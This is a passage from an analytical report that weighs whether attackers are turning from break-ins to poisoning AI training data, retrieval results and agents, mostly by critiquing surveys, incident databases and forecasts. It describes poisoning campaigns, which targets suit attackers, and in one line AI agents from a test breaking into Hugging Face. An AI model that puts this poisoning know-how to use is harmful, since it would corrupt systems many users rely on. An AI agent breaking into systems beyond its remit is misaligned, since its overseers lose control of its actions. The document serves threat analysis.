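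Opponents argue that poisoning hurts the wrong people. The Monash academics themselves acknowledge that users trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harm it is meant to resist. 24sata's *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’* makes the same objection to Poison Fountain, which it says could hurt everyone who relies on AI for searches and summaries. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* focuses more on the risk to hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose systems often train on narrower data with fewer checks.

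TechRadar's concern applies more to insiders than to these campaigns. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records won't collect a protester's web page by accident, but an employee could alter the records. The hospital might still be affected if it built its system on a general model that somebody else had poisoned.

The objection about other users also applies more strongly to some methods than others. An artist who uses Nightshade alters only her own pictures, and they affect a model only if a developer trains on them. If the attack works, a user who asks for a dog gets a cat and can see the mistake. If the developer detects the altered pictures and discards them, the artist still gets what she wanted. Poison Fountain, by contrast, succeeds only if models get worse. A programmer who relies on a degraded model may not notice a bug in the code it writes, and that bug could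 harm his customers, who had nothing to do with scraping.

Poisoning may also be illegal, though the law isn't clear. The Monash academics say that American or British computer-misuse laws might apply, and that interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms of service. Segre asks whether artists could be liable if a model trained on their altered pictures harmed someone else. A victim would first have to trace the harm to particular pictures among hundreds of millions, which would be extremely difficult.

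Attack and protection are already hard to tell apart. Stuff mentions Silverer, a tool developed by Monash University and the Australian Federal Police that lets people alter their own photos to stop others from using them in deepfakes. A count that treated every deliberately altered picture as an attack would include these people.

### People who were not intruders before

Poison Fountain and the Reddit group both started in 2026, which is some evidence that more people are trying to corrupt AI systems. Their members, like the Twitter users who turned Tay abusive, needed no hacking experience. Nothing in the reports on these campaigns suggests that the participants used to break into computers, although nobody can check this for anonymous members.

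The two insider cases aren't evidence that intruders are changing their methods either. Tian already had access to his team's systems, and Wang used a login he had kept. Both wanted computing resources, for themselves or for other people. As models become more expensive to train, more employees may have disputes over these resources, and an angry employee can waste a lot of money by spoiling a single training run.

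## Surveys, incident records and intrusion reports: do the counts show a shift?

Even well-documented individual cases can't show how common data poisoning is or whether attackers are switching to it. People who argue that attackers are switching usually cite surveys, especially one from 2025 in which 26% of British and American organisations said they had suffered data poisoning. Counts from AI incident databases and intrusion reports give much less support to the claim.

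### The survey behind "one in four"

The 26% comes from IO (formerly ISMS.online), which sells software for complying with security standards. IO said in a press release that more than one in four organisations had "fallen victim to AI data poisoning in the past year". The trade press repeated this as fact, for instance in Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*.

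Between 23 July and 7 August 2025, the market research firm Censuswide surveyed 3,001 cybersecurity and information security managers for IO, 2,000 in Britain and 1,001 in the United States. The survey asked which types of security incident the respondent's business had experienced in the last 12 months, and "AI data poisoning" was one of the options. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) describes such attacks as a way to sabotage models and create backdoors, but doesn't mention any definition shown to respondents. Managers might reasonably have chosen this option for problems that weren't attacks, such as a chatbot repeating nonsense from a web page or bad data that took a week to clean up.

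The other answers give some idea of how far to trust this one.

| Type of incident | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 21% | 31% |
| Phishing | 12% | 30% |
| Cloud breach | 10% | 27% |
| AI data poisoning | no figure | 26% |
| Network intrusion | 16% | 24% |
| Authentication breach | 2% | 20% |
| Ransomware | 29% | 19% |

On these numbers, poisoning is more common than ransomware and nearly as common as phishing, which is hard to believe. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked because they receive a demand for money, whereas specialists with full access to a model often fail to find a backdoor. The phishing figures are also oddly low, since nearly every business receives phishing emails. Some respondents must have counted only attacks that succeeded, and others may have counted anything they noticed.

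A company can suffer poisoning in the strict sense only if it trains or fine-tunes a model, or uses one that somebody else has poisoned. If half the companies in the survey trained models and the other half had nothing to poison, the 26% figure would mean that attackers had poisoned 52% of the companies that trained models. Muncaster reports that 79% of respondents had adopted new technologies "like AI and machine learning" in the past year, but the question also covered blockchain, and a company that buys an AI product doesn't necessarily train a model.

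IO's survey contradicts its chief product officer's claim that attackers are replacing data theft with poisoning. Sam Peters told TechInformed, "Instead of stealing and leaking data, the goal is to pollute it." But the share of organisations reporting a data breach rose from 21% to 31%, and the share reporting a network intrusion rose from 16% to 24%. The report gives no 2024 figure for poisoning, so it can't show that poisoning increased.

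### Why the answers are unreliable

The question about fines is a useful check on the survey, because outsiders know roughly how often regulators impose them. In 2025, 71% of respondents said their business had been fined in the past year for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules. In 11% of cases the fines came to more than £501,000. Regulators in Britain and the United States fine far fewer than seven in ten companies a year. The previous year's result was even stranger, with 0% reporting no fine. A change in the questionnaire is a much likelier explanation than better compliance for the rise from 0% to 29%, which Muncaster calls "heartening".

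Several other answers changed just as sharply. The share of respondents who named having too many separate IT tools as a challenge rose from 1% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. The share who required suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a British security certificate, rose from 8% to 43%. The 2024 survey also included Australia, but that can't account for changes of this size. Perhaps respondents could choose more answers in 2025.

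Deepfakes are the closest precedent for the poisoning figure because they were also a new AI threat that appeared suddenly in the results. According to ISMS.online's *Executive Insights*, the share of businesses affected by deepfakes rose from 0% in the 2023 report to more than 40% in 2024, then fell to 20% in 2025. The 2025 report describes this as a drop of 13%, which doesn't match a fall from 40% to 20% in either percentage points or relative terms. A researcher who took the 2024 figure at face value would have reported a surge, but the share halved within a year.

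IO's *Business Confidence in Surviving a Major Cyber-Attack Plunges* (2026) introduces the next edition, for which Censuswide surveyed 3,000 managers in September 2026. It covers the first chapter, on how well companies prepare for incidents, and gives no figure for poisoning. If a later chapter gives one, it will be only roughly comparable with the 2025 figure, because the new sample comes from a list of named industries.

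### How a rare event becomes one in four

Surveys exaggerate rare events even when nearly everyone answers in good faith. Suppose that attackers have poisoned data at 1% of companies, that every victim reports it, and that 20% of the other companies wrongly report an attack. The survey would then show a rate of 20.8% (1% plus 20% of 99%), and about 95% of the reported attacks would be false.

More generally, let p be the share of companies that attackers really poisoned, s the share of those victims that say yes, and f the share of all other companies that wrongly say yes. The survey reports

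r = s·p + f·(1 − p)

which gives p = (r − f) / (s − f). For IO's result, r is 26%. If every victim says yes, so that s is 100%, the true share depends on f as follows.

| Share of unaffected companies that wrongly say yes | True share of companies poisoned |
|---|---|
| 5% | 22.1% |
| 15% | 12.9% |
| 20% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 1.3% |

Raising f from 20% to 25% cuts the estimate by more than four-fifths. Surveying more people doesn't help, because a larger sample reduces random sampling error but not the share of wrong answers. With 3,001 respondents, the sampling error is already only about 1.6 percentage points either way.

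Nobody knows f for this survey, but the answers about fines suggest that it could be high. If regulators really fined a few per cent of these companies, then about 70% of the rest wrongly said they had been fined, and a question about fines is much clearer than one about "AI data poisoning". So it is quite believable that 25% of unaffected companies wrongly reported poisoning.

The survey can also undercount poisoning, because a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. If only half the victims know about the poisoning and f is 20%, the estimated true share rises from 7.5% to 20%. The survey is therefore compatible with almost no poisoning or a great deal of it. Researchers could fairly easily get a rough estimate of f by adding an invented type of attack to the list of answers and measuring the share of respondents who claim to have suffered it.

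### Other surveys, other numbers

The Gartner survey that VentureBeat cites had more modest results. It found that 41% of organisations had experienced an AI security incident. In 60% of the incidents, somebody inside the organisation had compromised data, and 27% were malicious attacks on the organisation's AI systems. If these shares apply evenly across companies, about 11% of organisations (27% of 41%) had suffered a malicious attack on their AI. That figure would include model theft and evasion as well as poisoning.

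Straight after these findings, VentureBeat adds that 30% of cyberattacks on AI will involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial samples. This is a forecast that Gartner first made in 2019, but readers could easily mistake it for another survey result. Further down, the article says that nearly 30% of organisations using AI had experienced data poisoning, and attributes this to an unnamed 2023 Gartner report. That is hard to reconcile with the Gartner survey in which about 11% had suffered any malicious attack on AI. The 30% may come from a different survey with a broader question, or it may be the old forecast misreported as a finding.

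The same article reports that 77% of companies in a study by HiddenLayer had identified "AI-related breaches". The rest weren't sure, so apparently no company ruled one out. HiddenLayer, which later found the fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face, sells protection for AI models. An "AI-related" breach could range from a poisoned model to an employee pasting customer records into a chatbot.

*77% of Organizations Experienced Agentic AI-Related Security Incidents in the Past Year* shows more clearly how much the wording matters. IRONSCALES, which sells email security, also hired Censuswide, which questioned 501 American IT and security staff. The 77% comes from a question about whether an AI agent or tool had acted on content that was "malicious, misleading, or unauthorized". An assistant that summarised an inaccurate web page would count. The figure fell to 57% when the question was about confirmed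 cases. Among organisations that had had an incident, 41% said that an attacker had used an AI tool in a phishing attempt, where AI is the attacker's tool rather than the target.

*Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), a poll of 201 senior American security leaders by the IT-services company Cognizant, found that 83% of the organisations had an AI-related security incident in the last 24 months. It also found that 93% reported experiencing prompt injection and 92% "context poisoning", which usually means planting false material in what a model reads or remembers. These figures are inconsistent, because the share of organisations that had one kind of AI incident can't be larger than the share that had any.

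The 93% and 92% may leave out companies that had no incident, in which case about 77% of the sample (93% of 83%) had experienced prompt injection. Or Cognizant may have taken the 38% of leaders who named prompt injection as a top concern and found that 93% of them had suffered an AI incident of any kind. The report calculates "incident rates" this way for other subgroups, including those with a chief information security officer, whose rate is also 93%. If it did the same here, the prompt injection figure doesn't measure how many companies experienced prompt injection. The same doubt applies to data poisoning, which Cognizant lists among the threats with the highest incident rates.

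Survey results also depend on who is asked. Thales, a French technology company that sells data-security products, based a 2026 report on a survey of 3,120 people in 20 countries. Help Net Security's *AI risk moves into the security budget spotlight* (2026) reports that 78% of chief executives, presidents and managing directors knew of no breach of their organisation's on-premises systems, compared with 58% of all respondents. Executives may not hear about smaller breaches, or may prefer not to mention them. If people in the same survey differ this much about breaches, their answers about something as obscure as a corrupted training set can't be very precise.

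Surveys by different firms disagree just as widely. Thales found that 59% of respondents had experienced deepfake attacks, IRONSCALES put deepfake incidents at 84%, and IO's figure was 20%. Some variation is expected because the surveys covered different countries, company sizes and dates. But with results this far apart, surveys can't show whether an attack has become somewhat more common.

### A check against companies with known breaches

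IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report has a firmer basis, because every organisation in it has suffered a breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studies the breaches, and IBM funds the research and analyses the results. The 2026 edition covers breaches at 602 organisations in the year to February 2026. More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications (IBM, 2026). Alston Privacy puts the figure at 21%, up from 13% a year earlier.

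IBM's 2025 edition makes IO's result look even less likely. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* reports that 13% of the 600 breached organisations in IBM's study had suffered an AI-related breach of any type. IO's survey from the same summer found that 26% of organisations in general, breached or not, had suffered data poisoning. For both to be right, poisoning alone would have to be twice as common among organisations in general as all AI-related breaches were among breached ones. The two surveys don't measure quite the same thing, since poisoning needn't involve a breach in IBM's sense. The hotelier who plants fake reviews, for example, doesn't break into any system. Even so, the managers IO surveyed would have to have noticed a very large number of outside attacks that left no trace in breach investigations.

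The rise from 13% to 21% is the best statistical evidence that attackers are paying more attention to AI systems. The increase, from roughly 78 organisations in one year to 126 in the next, is too large to dismiss as sampling noise, although neither group was a random sample. Part of it probably reflects the spread of AI, because a company that installs a chatbot gives attackers one more target. To separate the spread of AI from greater attention by attackers, IBM would need to report breaches as a share of the companies that had AI systems in each year.

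A rise in attacks on AI does not necessarily mean a rise in poisoning. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. The most common causes were compromised APIs (the connections that programs use to exchange data), applications or plug-ins, at 27%, and badly configured cloud services, also at 27%. The two costliest types of incident were prompt injection and model inversion, in which an attacker works out private training data from a model's answers but does not corrupt it.

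IBM's summaries give no separate share for poisoning, so the 21% could include some. An intruder who gets in through a plug-in might then alter training data. But if poisoning had been the main way of attacking these companies' AI, IBM would probably have named it instead of describing the causes only as familiar weaknesses.

### What incident databases count

An incident database avoids the problem of careless survey respondents, because someone has to describe a particular event for each entry. But besides poisoning, it includes other kinds of attack and events that weren't attacks.

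ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue, lists both Tay and the VirusTotal uploads of 2020 as real attacks. Tay is probably poisoning, but the evidence for the VirusTotal case is much weaker. ATLAS also includes exercises by researchers, such as the one who registered a company's name on Hugging Face and waited for its employees to join. Such exercises suit a catalogue meant to teach defenders how attacks work, but they should be left out of a count of what criminals have done. Anyone who totals the entries under "poisoning" without reading them will count the exercises along with the real attacks.

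Other databases collect press reports of AI incidents, and journalists use the word "poisoning" loosely. The AI Incident Database includes PoisonGPT, a demonstration by researchers. The OECD's database includes the promotional prompts that Microsoft found and the planted smartwatch reviews in China, although nobody has shown that either affected a model's training.

Of these six entries, only Tay is a probable case of an attacker corrupting what a model learned, and VirusTotal is a possible one. The sample is small and unrepresentative, so the proportion is weak evidence about the databases as a whole. Still, a total that included all such entries could be several times too high.

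The definition also affects the trend. Chatbots that search the web for ordinary users became common only in the last few years, so a database that counts retrieval poisoning would show hardly any cases before then and many afterwards. The increase would be real, but much of it would come from marketers, pranksters and fraudsters who used to manipulate search engines. A count restricted to training data might show no increase over the same years. A database's growth may also reflect its editors' interest, since they add old cases as well as new ones, and they can include only reported cases.

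### Four "real-world" cases

Specialist reports can contain the same mistake on a smaller scale. Hershkovitz wrote his memorandum for a project supported by Israel's National Cyber Directorate and defence ministry. He presents four "prominent real-world" cases as evidence that a range of hostile actors have "already produced" poisoning incidents, but researchers carried out two of the four.

| Case | Who did it | What it establishes |
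|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users | A real attack that probably changed what the chatbot had learned |
| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | Researchers at Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere | An attacker could have altered these datasets |
| Pravda network | A web company in Crimea | Propaganda reached web archives and chatbots' search results, but nobody has shown that it changed a trained model |
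| Warfarin dosing, 2018 | Researchers | Poisoned records can badly mislead a dosing model |

The memorandum discloses this. It calls the warfarin study "a controlled research study" and reports that the attack changed the recommended doses of 75% of patients by an average of 93%. Its account of Wikipedia and LAION also names the research institutions. The problem is the framing around these accounts. The introduction to the four cases attributes the second to "technically sophisticated adversaries", and the executive summary refers to "manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION" without mentioning that researchers were showing what an attacker could do. The next part opens by calling poisoning "an operational threat executed by a diverse ecosystem of actors". Without the two research cases, that statement rests on a prank from 2016 and a propaganda network.

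The description of the Pravda network is also stronger than the evidence. Hershkovitz writes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data" and says its Wikipedia links produced "concrete narrative shifts", such as a description of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an "internal conflict". But DFRLab and CheckFirst, which counted the links, didn't report how many of the linked sentences were false or show that the network's staff had added them.

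### Poisoning as a service

The memorandum claims that criminal groups "now also offer 'data poisoning-as-a-service,'" renting out access to compromised datasets and models. If true, this would be good evidence of a shift, because it would mean that enough customers want poisoning to support a market like the one for ransomware.

Hershkovitz supports it with a footnote listing six sources. Three are academic papers on how poisoning and other attacks on machine learning work. The others are a blog post by Lumenova, an AI company, about how data poisoning can corrupt models; an article on the website AI Competence, *The Business Model of Data Poisoning-as-a-Service*; and a January 2025 post whose title says that poisoning and other attacks "could increase in 2025". None is an indictment, an advertisement from a criminal forum, or an investigation by a company that had bought the service. The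 memorandum names no seller, price or victim.

A claim about contractors who work for states has a similar problem. Hershkovitz writes that investigators have traced "several recent poisoning incidents" involving public model repositories and "AI middleware" to them. The sources in the footnote include *BadNets*, a well-known 2017 academic paper on planting backdoors, NIST's taxonomy, and a conference paper about attacks on "database middleware". The word "middleware" may come from that last title, but the paper is about a possible attack, not one that a contractor carried out.

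The memorandum names two real operations in which states worked with outsiders, and neither is an attack on AI. The first is NotPetya, a clear example of conventional intrusion, in which destructive malware led the United States to charge six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020. The second involved a group of pro-Chinese Wikipedia editors.

None of this proves that criminals don't sell poisoning. Chinese GEO providers already sell something close when they offer to feed chatbots false information about a client's rivals, though they do it by publishing web pages rather than renting out hacked datasets. Criminals who had poisoned a bank's fraud detector would also have good reason to keep quiet. But a claim that a market exists should be supported by evidence of at least one sale.

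### What intruders are doing instead

Companies that investigate break-ins have better evidence about attackers' methods because they examine the affected computers. X-Force, IBM's security research and response team, found that attackers most often got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities, which they did in 40% of the incidents it observed in 2025, according to The AI Track's *IBM 2026 X-Force Threat Index Reports 44 Percent Rise in App Exploits*. Attackers could exploit many of these vulnerabilities without logging in.

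X-Force also counted 109 active ransomware and extortion groups, up from 73 the year before. That increase alone might only mean that large groups had split into smaller ones, and X-Force did find that the ten largest accounted for a smaller share of attacks. The number of publicly disclosed victims, a better measure, rose by about 12%.

Counts of extortion victims are the nearest thing to a test of whether attackers are replacing intrusion with data poisoning. Extortion groups depend on break-ins for their income and often name their victims to put pressure on them, so outsiders can follow their activity from year to year. If these criminals were leaving intrusion for poisoning in large numbers, the counts should have fallen. The counts are imperfect because gangs sometimes invent victims and some victims pay to stay off the list. They also can't rule out that a few groups switched while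 others took their place, and they don't cover spies, who don't publicize their intrusions.

Surveys give the same general picture as X-Force, though with all the weaknesses of surveys. In IBM's study of breached organisations, 39% reported a ransomware incident, up from 34%. In Thales's survey, 67% of respondents named the theft of passwords and other credentials as a leading technique against the systems that manage cloud services. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, found that social engineering, or tricking people into giving access or information, was the most common attack on its European respondents' organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* gives the share as 46%. The sources differ on which method is most common, as one would expect from different questions put to different people,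 but exploited software, stolen passwords and deceived employees are all ways of breaking in.

The comparison is biased, however, because companies call in investigators when they find an intruder, and the investigators look for signs of intrusion. X-Force would probably never hear of a model that was poisoned without a break-in. The reports are therefore poor evidence that poisoning is rare, even though they are good evidence that intrusion is thriving.

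### Attackers' use of AI

The clearest change in attackers' behaviour is their use of AI to carry out familiar attacks. IBM says one in four malicious breaches in its 2026 study was "AI-enabled", a 56% increase, which implies about 16% the year before. Most involved deepfake impersonation or malware made with the help of AI. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* lists phishing as the third main type. AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, about $1 million more than the average for all breaches.

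The one-in-four figure needs some of the same caution as IO's. A company may realise afterwards that a caller with the finance director's voice was a deepfake, but it can seldom tell whether a person or a language model wrote a phishing email, so some respondents may have guessed. IBM also sells AI security tools, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. But someone who took a deepfake call can at least describe it, and IBM's result fits what Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected. Muncaster quotes the centre's assessment that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make parts of intrusion operations more effective, including writing malware and finding vulnerabilities.

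In IBM's figures, breaches that targeted AI rose by about 62% (from 13% to 21%) and AI-enabled breaches rose by 56%, so the two grew at similar rates. Both figures describe breaches, and neither is evidence that attackers had stopped breaking in, though someone arguing for a shift could fairly cite the first.

AI probably does more for intruders than for someone trying to poison a commercial model. IBM claims in its commentary that advanced models can cut the time needed for an attack from weeks to hours. Even if that is exaggerated, AI removes some of the slowest work in a break-in by helping intruders find vulnerabilities and write convincing emails. An outsider who wants to plant text in training data can also have a model write it, but getting the text into the data was always the harder part. For retrieval poisoning, however, an attacker mostly needs text that AI can easily write, as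 the AI-written reviews of the non-existent smartwatch showed, so AI should make planted web pages more common too.

Attackers who get better at breaking into companies could also do more poisoning, because an intruder who reaches training data can alter it. Investigators who found a stolen password but missed the altered data would count the attack only as an intrusion.

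## Forecasts since 2019 and how they have fared

Analysts predicted a rise in data poisoning before anyone had tried to count the attacks. The best-known prediction came in 2019 from Gartner, which sells research and advice to corporate IT departments. Gartner put a figure of 30% on such attacks, and security companies were still quoting it after the forecast's deadline had passed.

### Gartner's 30%

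In October 2019 Gartner presented ten technology trends at a conference, the last of which was "AI security". Gartner's ebook on the trends, *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), gives the original wording of its prediction that "Through 2022, 30% of all AI cyberattacks will leverage" training-data poisoning, theft of an AI model, or adversarial samples (inputs crafted to fool a finished model, known as evasion) to attack AI-powered systems. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) quotes the same sentence and dates it to October 2019. The press release Gartner (2019) issued on 21 October names the trend but omits the figure.

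The ebook doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at 30% or give the share in 2019. Most of the ten trends come with a similarly bold prediction. For example, Gartner predicted that through 2023, 30% of IT departments would extend their rules on personal devices to cover "augmented humans in the workforce", but very probably fewer than 1% did.

A broader version of the prediction about cyberattacks appeared almost at once. Maddox (2019), covering the conference for TechRepublic, quotes the Gartner analyst David Cearley as saying that by 2022 these methods would feature in "30% of all cyberattacks". Cearley also edited the ebook, which has the narrower wording, so he may have misspoken or Maddox may have missed a word. *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?* (Hiter, 2021), an article for CIO Insight, also applied the 30% to all cyberattacks. The site updated the article in February 2023 but still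 presented the prediction for 2022 as a forecast.

Dropping the word "AI" greatly increases the number of attacks forecast. If a country suffers 1,000 cyberattacks and 20 of them are "AI cyberattacks", the forecast is six attacks of the three kinds with the ebook's wording and 300 with the other. Hiter also reports that only a "small handful" of attacks on machine learning had succeeded in the real world, which is hard to reconcile with the three kinds making up 30% of all cyberattacks unless nearly all of them failed.

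Other writers kept the word "AI" but left out the date, so their readers would take an expired forecast for a current one. Dash (2023), in *How Common are Adversarial Attacks on AI?*, quoted the prediction without "Through 2022" in August 2023, eight months after the period had ended. Dash was writing for AIShield, a Bosch business that sells protection for AI systems. VentureBeat also left out the date, in an article that must have appeared after the period ended because it cites an American threat assessment from 2024.

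### Why nobody can score it

Nobody can tell whether Gartner was right, because nobody counted "AI cyberattacks" and the ebook doesn't define the term, which could mean attacks on AI systems or attacks that use AI. On the same page, the ebook's example of how attackers use AI is a phishing email that machine learning has tailored to its victim. If such emails count, the total is vast and poisoning is a tiny part of it.

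Gartner also pooled three very different kinds of attack. If 300 out of 1,000 AI cyberattacks were evasion and none were poisoning, the prediction would still be correct. This is plausible because spammers constantly reword messages to get past machine-learning filters. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* describes a talk in which a Microsoft speaker stressed that attacks on machine learning were already happening. His evidence was evasion of spam filters and content moderation.

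One operation can also belong to several categories. Microsoft reported in 2020 that attackers who stole a model often then used it for evasion, and that they combined these methods with phishing. A group that phished an employee, copied a spam filter and then worked out how to beat it might count as one AI cyberattack, as two, or as an ordinary intrusion.

The closest thing to an assessment of the forecast is Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions*, published in January 2023, a few weeks after the forecast period ended. It describes attacks on machine learning as "not common today" but likely to become more so. In 2020 Microsoft had reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years, without giving any figures. The two statements are compatible, because attacks can increase and still be rare. Rare attacks could have made up 30%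 of all AI cyberattacks, if those were rare too, but not 30% of all cyberattacks, so the version of the forecast in CIO Insight was almost certainly wrong.

### "Can", "will" and "are"

Someone who warns about data poisoning may mean that attackers can do it, that they probably will, or that they are already doing it. Several well-known warnings start with one of these claims and end with another.

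An IBM blog post about talks at the 2021 RSA security conference called the poisoning of AI-based security software "likely the next big cybersecurity risk". Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, whose keynote was the basis for the post, made a more modest claim in the passage it quotes, that attackers may be able to influence the samples a model trains on. The post later treats the attacks as already under way, saying that threat actors "are using data poisoning" to get into defenders' tools and that "this increase" may make businesses reluctant to rely on them. It names no victim and gives no count. IBM sells security products and services, so it had something to gain from both the warning and the advice that followed, which was to keep using AI tools but check them more carefully.

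The Bloomberg columnist Tim Culpan, who had no security product to sell, wrote about the same danger in a column that The Japan Times carried in April 2022. He claimed only that attackers could do it, citing two research talks. In one, Cheng Shin-ming and Tseng Ming-huei showed that poisoning less than 0.7% of the data submitted to a machine-learning defence could let malicious code past it. In the other, the doctoral student Giorgio Severi pointed out that attackers could exploit security companies' use of crowd-sourced malware samples. Culpan named no real attack, although someone had used shared samples this way in 2013 to make Microsoft's antivirus system block printer software.

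NIST, a public agency, doesn't sell security products either, but its January 2024 announcement of the taxonomy's previous edition led to some alarming headlines. One line in its opening summary stated that AI systems can malfunction when exposed to untrustworthy data and that "attackers are exploiting this issue". The announcement didn't include the number of attacks or any trend in them.

ITPro covered NIST's announcement under the headline *Hackers are deliberately "poisoning" AI systems to make them malfunction*, and its subheading described poisoning attacks as "growing in both intensity and scale". Nothing in the announcement supports the word "growing". DHInsights (2024), a health-technology site, more carefully wrote that attackers "can" poison AI systems. NIST was partly to blame for the confusion, because it mentioned real attackers in its summary without explaining which of the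 four kinds of attack they had used.

### Official forecasts to 2027 and 2030

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, asked experts in autumn 2023 to rate 21 threats for the year 2030. It invited 33 people and 24 took part, 13 of them very actively. Mattioli and Malatras (2024), in *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030*, ranked the threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. "Abuse of AI" came ninth, with 3.43 for impact and 3.86 for likelihood. The likelihood rating had risen from 3 in the previous edition, while the impact rating had fallen from 4. (The report's table of changes shows a rise of 0.86 for both, which is a mistake.)

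This is a claim about likelihood, but 3.86 isn't a probability, and Mattioli and Malatras state that the ratings aren't based on past incidents or other statistics. They link the higher rating to wide publicity for new AI applications. The AI abuse category is also very broad. ENISA's *Foresight 2030 Threats* (2024), a booklet on the same exercise, includes disinformation, the collection of biometric data and military robots in it, with data poisoning last on the list. Its example is a "what if" story in which a state-sponsored group manipulates the training data of a police algorithm before an election. The experts never rated poisoning separately, so nobody could check in 2030 whether they had been right about it.

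They also ranked unpatched and out-of-date systems fourth, which fits the recent evidence that intruders most often get in through software vulnerabilities. But they ranked AI-enhanced cyberattacks only 16th, well below "Abuse of AI". That already looks too low, because the use of AI has since become the clearest change in attackers' behaviour. One participant objected to the method, arguing that people who rate whether current threats will grow won't notice new ones.

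The forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been more accurate so far. In January 2024, the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Surveys and incident reports since then suggest that both have increased, but it isn't clear from them how much of the increase was due to AI.

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) is the official forecast most relevant to whether attackers will turn to data poisoning. NCSC considered it highly likely that AI would make intrusions more frequent and more damaging by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". It also expected attackers to exploit companies' AI systems, and named prompt injection, software vulnerabilities and supply-chain attacks as ways to reach other systems through them. The report doesn't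 mention data poisoning, although a supply-chain attack could involve a poisoned model.

That omission isn't a forecast that poisoning will stay rare. The assessment covers the use of AI in intrusion and explicitly excludes influence operations, so it doesn't address propaganda networks or planted reviews. The centre is a government body with no products to sell, and it defines terms such as "highly likely" as set ranges of probability.

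The centre judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. That already looks doubtful, because in July 2026 AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. The agents weren't working for a criminal or a state, so the centre could argue that the case is different, but the break-in showed that the capability had arrived early. If anything, this makes the forecast of more intrusion look stronger.

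Also in May 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on protecting the data behind AI systems. It treats maliciously modified data as one of the main risks and recommends precautions such as digital signatures and cryptographic hashes. Such guidance gives good reason to protect a dataset, but it is based on what attackers could do and doesn't forecast that attacks will increase.

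Gartner (2025) expects misuse of generative AI across borders to cause 40% of "AI data breaches" by 2027. Like an earlier Gartner forecast, this predicts a share of a category that few people count. In June 2025, Gartner listed data poisoning among the threats to AI agents in a release about "guardian agents", which are AI systems that supervise other agents. The release mainly forecast that guardian agents would take 10–15% of the market for agentic AI by 2030. Gartner (2026) predicts that AI applications will account for half the work of responding to security incidents by 2028. This forecast would be easier to check than the one about breaches, if companies recorded the hours they spent on each incident. Gartner also tells security leaders to evaluate AI security platforms, and companies pay it for advice on such products.

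### Would poisoning pay?

Warnings about a shift to data poisoning usually rest on a few plausible arguments: content is cheap to plant, language models read the open web, AI agents act on what they read, and defenders have trouble detecting poisoned data. But an attacker who poisons training data may wait a long time for a result, doesn't know whether any model will learn from it, and gets little feedback, while a break-in can produce results immediately.

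A rough calculation shows how much these things matter to a criminal. Let c be the cost of an attempt, p its chance of success, G the gain, and d the value today of a dollar that arrives later. The expected profit is

p × G × d − c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a criminal is choosing between two attacks, either of which would bring in $200,000 if it worked. A phishing campaign costs $1,000, has a 2% chance of success and pays within days. Poisoning the next large commercial model costs $500, has a 1% chance of success and pays after 18 months. Criminals risk arrest and quarrel with their partners, so suppose this one values a dollar received in a year at only 67 cents today. A dollar received in 18 months is then worth about 54 cents.

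| | Phishing | Poisoning the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,000 | $500 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 1% |
| Value today of the $200,000 | $200,000 | about $109,000 |
| Expected profit | $3,000 | about $590 |

Even if AI wrote all the poisoned text for free, the expected profit from poisoning would rise only to about $1,090, little more than a third of the profit from phishing. If AI also halved the cost of the phishing campaign, the profit from phishing would rise to $3,500. The 250-document study is a similarly limited argument for a shift to poisoning, because its finding lowers the cost of what is already the cheapest part of the job.

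A larger payoff could change the answer. On these numbers, poisoning would match phishing if it brought in about $640,000. That isn't impossible, since a phished company is one victim and a popular model has millions of users. This is probably the best argument that criminals will eventually try to poison large models. But a criminal can only make money if the model does something he can profit from, such as running his code, before the developer notices the poisoning.

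Phishing also gives attackers more attempts and better feedback than data poisoning. At a 2% success rate, a criminal who makes 50 independent phishing attempts has about a 64% chance that at least one will work, and he can see which emails people opened and improve the next batch. An attacker trying to poison a commercial training run may get one or two chances a year. If the model doesn't behave as he hoped, he can't tell whether a filter removed his text, later training erased its effect, or the developer never collected it.

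### Which targets the arguments favour

Delay and lack of feedback are serious obstacles to poisoning the next big language model, but much less serious obstacles to poisoning other targets.

| Target | When the attacker can see a result | Who has most to gain |
|---|---|---|
| The next large commercial model | After its release, months later or more | Propagandists |
| A filter that retrains on users' reports | Within days or weeks | Spammers, sellers of fake reviews |
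| A chatbot that searches the web | Within hours or days | Marketers, fraudsters |
| An agent that makes payments or runs commands | As soon as it reads the planted text | Thieves |
| A company's private model | After the next retraining, if he has inside access | Disgruntled employees, intruders |

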